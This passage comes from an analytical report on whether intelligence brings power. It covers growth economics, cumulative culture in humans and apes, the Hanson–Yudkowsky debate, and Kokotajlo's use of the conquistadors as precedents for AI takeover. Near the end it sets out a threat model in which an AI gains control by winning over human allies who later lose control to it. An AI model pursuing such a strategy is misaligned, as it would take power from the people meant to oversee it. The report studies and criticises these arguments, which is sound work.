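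This number is weaker evidence for the master-resource argument than it looks, because Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for anything that altered how much a given amount of capital and labour produced, including slowdowns, speedups and better-educated workers. The number also includes the effects of workers moving from poor farms to efficient factories, savings from larger-scale production, and any errors in the figures for capital or hours. Moses Abramovitz, an economist who had found a similarly large residual a year earlier, called it a measure of our ignorance. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of research on the economics of invention, says the interpretation of the residual was controversial from the start. Some critics argue that equations of this kind fit the data well only because they restate an accounting identity, in which the value of output equals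 wages plus profits.

The subtraction also has the same problem as the vaccination campaign. A new kind of machine raises output only after somebody invents it and somebody else pays for it, and the equation divides the gain between capital and $A$ according to capital's share of income. Solow's method therefore understates the contribution of invention if companies bought more machines because inventors had made machines worth buying, and overstates it if most of the gain came from schools.

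Even a pure measure of invention would not measure intelligence. Americans were not 1.8 times as intelligent in 1949 as in 1909, but they had spent longer in school, and they used electric motors and chemical processes that people in several countries had been improving since before most of those Americans were born.

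## Whether intelligence explains human dominance over other animals

Advocates most often support the argument by comparing people with other animals, as Yudkowsky does with the Squishy Things and Bostrom with gorillas. Bostrom infers that if a slight mental advantage gave us dominance, a much larger one would give a mind much greater power. To judge that inference, we need to know what our dominance consists of and how much of it came from intelligence.

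### Cows, gnats and control

One way to measure dominance is by weight. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon each group of living things contains:

| Group | Carbon, in billions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Arthropods, such as insects and crustaceans | 1 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Plants | 450 |

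People and their livestock make up about 96% of the weight of all mammals, but arthropods outweigh people by about 17 to one. Livestock also outweigh people, yet people decide how many livestock there are. So when advocates say that humans dominate other animals, they must mean control rather than weight.

Human control over other species is uneven. People wiped out the dodo and could wipe out gorillas without meaning to, but centuries of effort have not got rid of rats or mosquitoes. Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and have no obviously greater control over the environment. Advocates can reply that elephants aren't trying to rule gnats, but a very large lead in intelligence still does not always bring control. Humans are the only species with broad control over the others, so the argument generalises from a single case.

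The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to Bostrom's argument in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size came earlier in human evolution than the small one Bostrom stresses, and it brought no comparable gain in power. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, a thousandfold difference, whereas a human brain is only three or four times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. If power rose steadily with brain size, chimpanzees would have far more power over mice than we have over chimpanzees. Bostrom compares the relation between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

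Brain weight is a crude measure of intelligence, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours. But Davis's objection doesn't depend on brain weight, because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice by any reasonable measure. Something other than a steady rise in brain power must distinguish humans from other animals. We also have precise hands, throw hard, and sweat enough to chase prey for hours in the heat. Most anthropologists who study the question, however, emphasize how people learn.

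### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

*The cognitive niche*, by the psychologist Pinker (2010), defends a view close to Yudkowsky's. Plants and animals have fixed defences, such as poisons and shells, and people overcome them by reasoning. A hunter can design a trap and improve it within his lifetime, while his prey needs many generations to evolve a response. Pinker also thinks that human intelligence evolved for a life in which people share knowledge and depend on one another, so he doesn't picture people reasoning alone.

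*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) accepts that people are probably more intelligent than chimpanzees, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes. But it argues that this is not enough to explain how a tropical species reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, because no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to live in even one of these places. The paper attributes this spread to *cumulative culture*, the stock of knowledge and tools that grows as people learn from one another over generations.

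Their main example is the Central Inuit of northern Canada, who hunted and gathered where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. They sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and made boots waterproof by sewing them with needles thinner than the thread. With no wood to burn, they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them. They made powerful bows from driftwood and antler by lashing a web of sinew to the back, because sinew resists stretching better than wood does.

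In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. His expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with three years' food and a large library, but everyone on it died. The local Netsilik people had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island and spent two winters there. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle sled dogs, and he and his crew survived.

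Franklin's fate is imperfect evidence, because he had 129 men to feed and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Lead from tinned food may also have poisoned the crew. Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia involved far fewer people. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how Burke took three men, five camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food from his base at Cooper's Creek to the northern coast. One of the men, Gray, died on the way back. The others reached the base just after their support crew had left.

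Burke, William Wills and John King then tried to live off the land. They failed to trap birds and rats, and could not work out how to catch the fish that local people kept giving them. They had seen those people make bread from nardoo, a fern, so they made it too. Nardoo is poisonous unless prepared correctly, and they didn't know how. They ate what seemed to be enough food but kept getting weaker, and Burke and Wills died. The Yantruwanta, an Aboriginal people of the area, took King in, and he lived with them for several months until a search party found him.

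The explorers and their neighbours had the same kind of brain, so a difference in knowledge can explain who starved, but a difference in intelligence can't. Because this comparison holds intelligence fixed, however, it can't show that intelligence was unimportant. King recovered because he could live with the Yantruwanta and share what they knew. According to Boyd and colleagues, people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and have never succeeded. Human success seems to need both a culture and a brain that can absorb it.

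A group can also lose knowledge. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland used to have kayaks, bows and fishing spears. Around the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make them, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group could not hunt caribou, and caught few of the fish that filled its streams. People remembered that the tools had existed but could not recreate them. They took up the tools again as soon as Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862. This is better evidence than the explorers' deaths, because the Polar Inuit were at home, had decades to think, and knew that a solution existed.

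### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If learning from others is the main difference between humans and apes, the difference should appear in young children before they have learned much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six concerned other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

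| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

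The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but were far ahead on the social ones, especially learning by watching. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which later help children develop the rest of their abilities.

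Two features of the study make that conclusion less secure. The children did better than the apes at several physical tasks that involved working out a hidden cause, such as the noise test. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would suit advocates better, since it is close to a general ability to predict. The test also compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Adult humans are much better than any ape at physical reasoning, and the study can't show how much of that later gain comes from culture and how much from continued brain growth.

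Children also copy more faithfully than apes do. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opened a puzzle box using some clearly unnecessary steps. Children copied every step, while chimpanzees mostly skipped the unnecessary ones. Skipping them was more efficient here, but faithful copying helps when nobody understands why a step matters. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. A cook who tasted the root halfway through might decide that the remaining steps were unnecessary, because small amounts of cyanide have no taste and cause harm slowly.

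### Why copying is not enough

Defenders of the reasoning view agree that people copy, but they think discoveries come from the intelligence of individuals and copying is only an easy way to spread them. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers found a flaw in this reasoning.

Suppose anyone who works out the best way to hunt gains 10 units of food but uses 4 on trial and error, for a net gain of 6. Someone who copies skips the trial and error, and gains 10 if the method still works and nothing if conditions have changed. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy a person who has recently worked the answer out, so they gain almost 10 on average and copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and their methods are more often out of date. Copying stops spreading when copied methods work only 60% of the time, because copiers then also gain 6 on average. Everyone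 now averages 6, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

Copying therefore makes a population better off only if it does something besides saving effort. It may let each generation improve on what the last one left. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the keel on the Greenland kayak. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, which kept veering off course when he put down his paddle. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him but, embarrassed by their clumsy versions, hid them below the waterline, where they happened to keep the boat straight. Hunters refined the design over the next fifty years. Reimer certainly thought about the problem, but the crucial improvement, putting the plate underwater, was an accident.

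### Three hundred thousand years

The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so for roughly 96% of our history people lived by hunting and gathering, without metal, writing or cities. If a human brain were enough to produce those things, they should have come sooner.

Advocates might reply that the early brains were not yet fully modern. The Moroccan skulls have faces like ours but longer, lower braincases, and brains reached their present shape only within the last 100,000 years or so. A late improvement in the brain could then explain the late arrival of complex technology. But *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) describes a difficulty for such explanations. Many signs of modern behaviour appeared at African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago,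 and later came back. An inherited improvement in the brain would not have come and gone like that, but skills can, as they did among the Polar Inuit.

Grace makes the same point about individuals by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average modern American. Bob's society gives him tools and knowledge, and also ways to coordinate with other people, such as banks, instant messages and the internet. In Alice's world, the largest act of coordination might be an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "nearly nothing", and that people without their culture are much like other animals.

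That is too strong, because Alice could learn everything Bob knows if she grew up beside him, and no chimpanzee could. Also, 300,000 years is short compared with the millions of years over which animals evolve new abilities, so going from stone tools to the Moon within the life of one species is very fast. The delay does count against the idea that a mind like ours, or a little better, quickly produces everything else by itself.

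### Does it take a crowd?

If knowledge builds up over generations, larger populations might build it up faster. Henrich (2004) proposed this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and some archaeologists believe that the Tasmanians' tools then became simpler over thousands of years. In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few, by luck or talent, do better than their teacher. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

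$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

- $\bar{z}$ is the average skill.
- $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- $\beta$ is how much learners differ from one another.
- $N$ is the number of learners.

With 1,000 learners, the bracket comes to about 7.5. The group then improves every generation at a skill for which $\alpha$ is 7 times $\beta$, but gradually loses a slightly harder skill for which $\alpha$ is 8 times $\beta$. Keeping the easier skill takes about 620 learners, and keeping the harder one takes about 1,670. On this account, the Tasmanians became too few to maintain their hardest skills, although no individual had become less intelligent.

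Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the assumptions of the model that links population size to skill. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, children mostly learn from their parents and not from the best expert available. When everyone in the model learns that way, population size no longer affects skill. People can also make up for lost talent by practising more, and a decline in skill doesn't force anyone to adopt simpler tools. If an epidemic kills some of a village's members and its daily catch with nets falls to 90 fish, the village may be content to keep using nets because it has fewer people to feed.

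The evidence on tools is also mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But a review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), reports that more than two thirds of all tests fail to support the population theory, and that the risk of food running out predicts hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Vaesen's paper also criticizes the theory, but Leiden University's announcement of it, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), says that no satisfying alternative explanation exists yet.

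This dispute is about population size, and both sides accept that people depend on what they learn from others. The dispute should make us cautious about claiming that more minds automatically mean more knowledge, which was Julian Simon's view and is a common assumption about large numbers of AI copies. How the minds are connected may matter more. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, credit the way hunter-gatherers live, in small camps whose members move often and mix with non-relatives.

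### Is learning from others a kind of intelligence?

Advocates can reasonably reply that learning is itself something brains do. Henrich and McElreath themselves report that primate species with larger brains for their body size are better at learning from others, solving problems alone and using tools, and that these three abilities are closely correlated. Boyd and colleagues add that a growing stock of useful knowledge would have favoured bigger brains to hold it. On this view, culture and intelligence developed together, so it makes no sense to credit one at the expense of the other.

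According to this reply, a mental ability still explains human dominance, but that ability is learning from others rather than inventing. Someone who is excellent at copying experts and remembering what they did may not be good at inventing a new tool. Advocates who expect a machine to gain wealth and weapons by thinking are mostly relying on its ability to invent.

Their other reply is that accumulation may need a minimum level of intelligence to start. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) models populations of learners and finds that those with very little capacity can't sustain social learning, because their neighbours' behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying. It also mentions findings that cumulative culture appears only after individuals pass thresholds of problem-solving ability. A minimum level would explain Davis's puzzle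 about why the long growth of brains from mice to apes brought no dominance, since none of those animals would have reached it.

A threshold answers Davis, but it also weakens Bostrom's inference. If a slight improvement in our ancestors' brains had a huge effect because it started the accumulation of culture, the effect came from passing a threshold we have already crossed. A further improvement might bring only an ordinary gain, unless there is another threshold above us, and nobody knows whether there is. The model also suggests that very capable learners rely less on one another because they can work things out for themselves. There could therefore still be a mind so able that it hardly needs a society, as the advocates imagine.

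An AI may not need to build up its own culture, because it can read ours, and Grace grants that it would probably do so better than people can. But much of human culture is not written down. The Yantruwanta had not written down how to prepare nardoo, and novices in Hong and colleagues' study found videos more helpful than AI models in the laboratory. Grace adds that what people get from society depends on their place in it. A citizen or an employee can do things with knowledge that someone without rights or a job can't, and people may choose not to give AI systems rights or jobs.

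Machines have one clear advantage in Henrich's model. People lose hard skills because they copy them imperfectly, but anyone can copy a program exactly. That makes $\alpha$ zero, so a single machine could keep a skill that a human tribe would need thousands of people to preserve. But exact copies don't vary, so $\beta$ is also zero and the group never improves by luck. Any progress would have to come from machines that think or learn differently after being copied.

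### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the last takeover

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether one group, or one machine, could get far ahead of everyone else. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand astonished professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team broke up without becoming dominant.

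Hanson doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He argues that most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which, as with the kayak keel, usually come from a large community of people who make and use them. Hanson compares the rise of humans over chimpanzees with the rise of farmers over hunters and of industry over farming. In each case, he argues, one group had a head start on a faster way of growing.

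Yudkowsky thinks farming is too modest to belong on that list. He counts only two successful takeovers of the world, apparently the first self-copying life and the human brain. He explains our success and Engelbart's failure by how much each gain helps to produce the next and how quickly a competitor can use what it makes. Human brains had a great deal of both, while Engelbart's team, with its text editor, had little. Hanson answered that he saw no reason why AI systems should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

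Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that accumulating ideas separated us from the apes, but disagree about where this can happen. Hanson expects it to happen across a whole community, because ideas spread. He thinks farming and industry caused milder inequality because competitors could increasingly learn from one another. Yudkowsky thinks it could happen inside one mind that improves itself. Human history favours Hanson's view, since every known case of cumulative culture involves many people. But no human could ever rewrite his own brain, so that history provides no evidence about a mind that can, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about most.

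### One mind and many

The comparison between humans and apes is weak support for claims about how much a single mind can achieve. The explorers Burke and Wills had human brains, which Yudkowsky credits with the Moon landing, yet they starved beside a creek full of fish. A machine somewhat cleverer than Burke, with no access to what other people know, would probably do only somewhat better than he did.

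A machine that has read everything is better placed, but its human rivals have access to the same knowledge, whereas chimpanzees never shared in what people learned. To gain a similar advantage over people, the machine would have to use that knowledge much better than they do, or add to it and keep the additions to itself. Grace thinks a moderately superhuman system is likely to do neither, since its owners would sell its work and its discoveries would become part of the knowledge everyone uses.

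The comparison would be much more worrying if a large society of machines worked together, built on one another's discoveries and kept them private. People would then be in something like the chimpanzees' position, and the outcome would depend a good deal on whether people could still understand and copy those discoveries.

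## Whether the Spanish and Portuguese conquests support the argument

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are a more relevant case for the argument than the comparison of people with apes, because both sides could plan, bargain and lie. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of these conquests to argue that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest edge in technology and in strategic and diplomatic cunning. He was responding to the view that a machine could take over only if it were stronger than everyone else combined, which is roughly the standard Bostrom sets for a "superpower".

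### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, ruled several million people from their island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way there and allied with others. He then took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him. In 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Mexica rose against the Spaniards and drove them out of the city, killing many of them, but the Spaniards returned in May 1521 with a much bigger army and won.

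Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, puts that final army at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, a textbook, gives fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and many times that number of allies. Kokotajlo's figures for the defenders are 80,000 to 300,000, which would make the two sides about equal. But according to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that 200 native soldiers fought beside each Spaniard and that their combined force was four to five times the size of the enemy's. If Restall is right, Cortés began the war heavily outnumbered and ended it with far more soldiers than the enemy. Kokotajlo also writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, but his own figures imply between a 160th and a 600th.

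Francisco Pizarro had about 170 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. At the town of Cajamarca he invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, killed his attendants and took him prisoner. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby, but they held back, and for months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive before killing him. The Spaniards did not complete their control of the region until 1572.

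The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its key ports. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success in saying that he completed this plan by 1513. Portugal's gains were still remarkable for a small kingdom on the other side of Africa.

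### Five hundred local warriors

Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered, but he doubts that it was enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly, and left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Spaniards must have had some other advantage, and guesses that it was cunning. They made ambitious plans that worked, and they judged well when they could get away with breaking a promise.

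The thought experiment removes more than cunning, however. Cortés was an outsider, but the 500 warriors would have belonged to one of the local peoples, whose enemies might have refused to follow them. They could not have claimed to speak for a powerful king overseas, a claim that Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing. They would also have had no immunity to European diseases and no ships bringing more men and horses.

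A rough version of the experiment took place in Peru. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent books on the conquests, Dyck (2024) mentions that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Under Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, the Incas rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake their capital, Cuzco. This fits Kokotajlo's guess, though the Incas had only a few of the weapons and the Spaniards already had local allies.

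People also disagree about how large the technological edge was, and the larger it was, the less cunning is needed to explain the result. Some military historians think that steel, horses and disciplined formations put any army from Europe or Asia so far ahead that it would probably have won once it had crossed the ocean. Kokotajlo, after reading more history, replied in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also said that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times.

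### Disease

Matthew Barnett, who reviewed Kokotajlo's post for a newsletter on AI alignment, objected that he had left out the main cause, disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other diseases to which the peoples of the Americas had no immunity. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived. Barnett added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

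Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in the Indian Ocean. He also argued that the conquerors were too heavily outnumbered for disease to close the gap. If an epidemic kills 90% of a population 10,000 times the size of an invading force, the invaders who conquer the survivors have still defeated a population 1,000 times their size. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by far more than 90%. The first epidemics probably killed a smaller share than 90%. In the same exchange, Barnett mentioned 40% for the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo recalled about half.

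In Mexico, the order of events supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox probably came with the fleet that the governor of Cuba sent in 1520, after Cortés had allied with several local peoples and taken Moctezuma hostage. The disease killed Moctezuma's successor and a great many others before the final siege, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies. If it had halved an army of 200,000 and an opposing army of 50,000, the first would still have outnumbered the second four to one. Smallpox spared most of the Spaniards, so it may do more to explain why they, rather than their allies, ruled Mexico afterwards than why Tenochtitlan fell.

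Europe's own experience is another reason to doubt that disease alone was enough. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and no band of a few hundred foreigners took over a large kingdom as a result. Barnett's objection is harder to answer for Peru, where the epidemic probably caused the civil war that gave Pizarro his opening. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, so an attacker won't have to wait long for one. That may be so, but the attacker would still need good timing, and Pizarro's was largely luck.

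Kokotajlo at first made a partial concession, limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading what he calls three giant history books, he withdrew the limit and wrote that his original claims were correct. One of the three combined William Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru, published in the 1840s. Dyck explains that writers in Prescott's tradition made brave and intelligent Europeans the main actors and gave Indigenous peoples secondary roles, so a reader looking for evidence of Spanish cunning would find plenty there. Kokotajlo's reading was not entirely one-sided, since another of the books was Charles Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited in support of his own position.

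### Allies with their own aims

Many historians now think "How did so few Spaniards win?" is the wrong question. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), denies that vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of Cortés and his 500 men a falsehood because it ignores tens of thousands of Mesoamerican guides, warriors and translators. Publishers Weekly summarises Restall's view as being that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives.

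Cortés's most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, whose state had been at war with the Mexica for decades. They fought Cortés before deciding to join him, and he claimed the alliance as his own strategy. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's book, Restall thinks scholars who accept this account overlook local politics and the fact that the Spanish routinely recruited native allies wherever they went. He now considers even the phrase "native allies" too Spanish in outlook, because local leaders often made the alliances. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, they were an established power using foreigners to help destroy an old enemy.

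These historians therefore doubt the accounts of Spanish cunning as well as the numbers. ICT News reports that Restall calls it a myth that the Spaniards won by sheer cunning, since the Aztecs were skilled diplomats who understood hardball politics. He credits disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel instead. Dyck adds that many histories of the conquest are little more than reworkings of Cortés's letters. Cortés wrote those letters to his king after disobeying the governor of Cuba, so he had good reason to present a lucky alliance as a brilliant plan.

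Kokotajlo tested his idea by posting predictions before he read Prescott. He was 65% confident that he would find the Aztecs at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but afterwards he marked that prediction "unclear". He was surprised by how quickly and thoroughly the Aztecs gathered intelligence about Cortés. But he also found that they knew little at first about Spanish tactics, such as cavalry charges and fighting at night, and that they learned fairly quickly, but only by losing battles.

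The historians' account explains how the Spaniards won but leaves open why they ended up in charge. If 200 native soldiers fought alongside each Spaniard, the allies could have killed the Spaniards the day after the victory. Instead, the Spaniards broke their treaties and eventually ruled the whole region. Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler instead exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards to become their master, and answers that cunning was only part of the reason. Later epidemics and a steady flow of settlers from Spain probably explain much of the rest. The Spaniards also took control more slowly than the fall of one city suggests. At first they left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

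Allies help least in explaining the Spanish victory at Cajamarca. Pizarro's small company captured the emperor Atahualpa without allies, and the thousands of Cañari and other warriors who later fought for the Spaniards joined only after his capture.

### Ships

In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that European expeditions overseas did not use the new tactics and large armies that had changed war within Europe. He says that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and especially by deferring to powerful states. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he denies that Europeans had any general military superiority before the late eighteenth century, and attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas and supremacy at sea as well as deference.

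Sea power explains much of Albuquerque's success. His ships carried heavy guns, and few fleets in the region could match them. A fleet can choose which port to attack, bring its own food and leave if the attack fails. Albuquerque also fought many battles on land, as Kokotajlo objects, but in most of them he was attacking or defending ports, where his ships could support him. The Portuguese made little attempt to conquer the large empires inland. They also had local help, including from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who urged Albuquerque to attack Goa.

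In Mexico the Spaniards built 13 small warships, which let them cut off Tenochtitlan from the lake around it. A Spanish shipbuilder directed the work. The design was very useful, but the Spaniards could use it only because thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried the timber over the mountains.

| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Struck in 1520, after the first alliances | Came before Pizarro | No part |
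| Division among the defenders | Old enemies and resentful subjects of the Mexica | A civil war that had just ended | Rivalries between ports and rulers |
| Local allies | Nearly all of the final army | Many, but only after Cajamarca | Some |
| Sea power | 13 ships on the lake | Carried the Spaniards there | Central |

Disease explains none of the Portuguese conquests, and sea power explains little of what happened at Cajamarca. The defenders were divided in all three cases. Kokotajlo's proposed explanation, the Europeans' experience of earlier conquests, isn't in the table, but the Europeans had that experience in all three cases too. Three cases can't separate the effect of division from the effect of experience, particularly since he chose all three because they succeeded.

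### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He replies that the conquistadors did not have many failures and only a few successes. Asked about failed expeditions at a later talk, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar.

| Expedition | European force | Outcome |
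|---|---|---|
| Francisco de Almeida, southern Africa, 1510 | About 150 men ashore | Khoikhoi herders killed him and some 60 others |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland | Four survived |
| Pedro de Alvarado, northern Inca empire, 1534 | About 500 | Many froze in the Andes; he found a rival already there and went home |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Over 600 | He died in 1542; about half his men reached Mexico |

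The leaders of these expeditions were experienced. Almeida, Albuquerque's predecessor in India, had destroyed a large enemy fleet a year before he died on a beach fighting people armed with spears and stones. Alvarado had been Cortés's deputy in Mexico. Narváez had commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, which had more men than Cortés's and the same weapons.

De Soto is the most telling case. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, where he saw Pizarro capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa. He took more than three times as many men to Florida as Pizarro had taken to Peru, and he too seized local chiefs as hostages. He conquered no territory, although he had the experience, equipment and cunning that are supposed to explain the conquests.

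Kokotajlo's defence is that the failed expeditions found no suitable target, because the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. De Soto did march through a land of many separate chiefdoms, where capturing one chief gave him no power over the next. But the Spaniards could take over the Inca empire quickly partly because so many people already obeyed one man, whom they only had to capture. The organisation of the defenders' society then mattered at least as much as the attackers' skill.

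### Experience, not talent

Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors' experience and does not claim that they were more intelligent than their opponents. He thinks it very unlikely that one small region would produce so many exceptional commanders at once. The Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades, and the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro talked to Cortés before leaving for Peru, while the Incas had heard nothing about events in Mexico.

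Kokotajlo later applied the same idea to Japan, which an American fleet forced to open its ports in the 1850s. He thought the technological gap was at least as large, but Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government that the expedition was coming. Japan's leaders stayed well away from the visitors, and the country kept its independence. Kokotajlo doubts that this was the main reason, but it fits his view that warning and experience protect a society.

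All of this is evidence about knowledge and strategy gained from earlier expeditions. The report's working definition of intelligence includes using such knowledge to steer events, but the conquests can't show that greater native ability would have had the same effect. Kokotajlo sees this gap and suggests that an AI's intelligence might give it the same benefits as experience. Perhaps it would, if the AI could work out how its opponents would react without having met any before. But the Spaniards' success doesn't support this, because they learned by trying. An AI could read about every recorded conquest, but so could the people trying to stop it, whereas Atahualpa had no account of Cortés to read.

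The conquests do refute the simpler belief that whoever starts with more soldiers, land and money will win. Anyone who counted resources in 1519 would have given Cortés no chance. They would have been wrong because they counted everything inside the empire as Moctezuma's, when a large part of it was available to anyone who offered his enemies a better deal. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. On that account, a newcomer only has to win over enough people to take the next step.

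He imagines an AI doing this through people who take its advice, beat those who don't, and find at the end that the AI is in charge. The Tlaxcalans are a fair model for those people. They used the Spaniards to win a war they had wanted to win for decades, and lost control only later, when the Spaniards needed them less. A newcomer could take control this way without being cleverer than its allies. How far greater ability could make up for a small start is a wider question (see the section on whether a lead in intelligence beats larger holdings of everything else).

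## Whether more intelligent people gain more wealth and power

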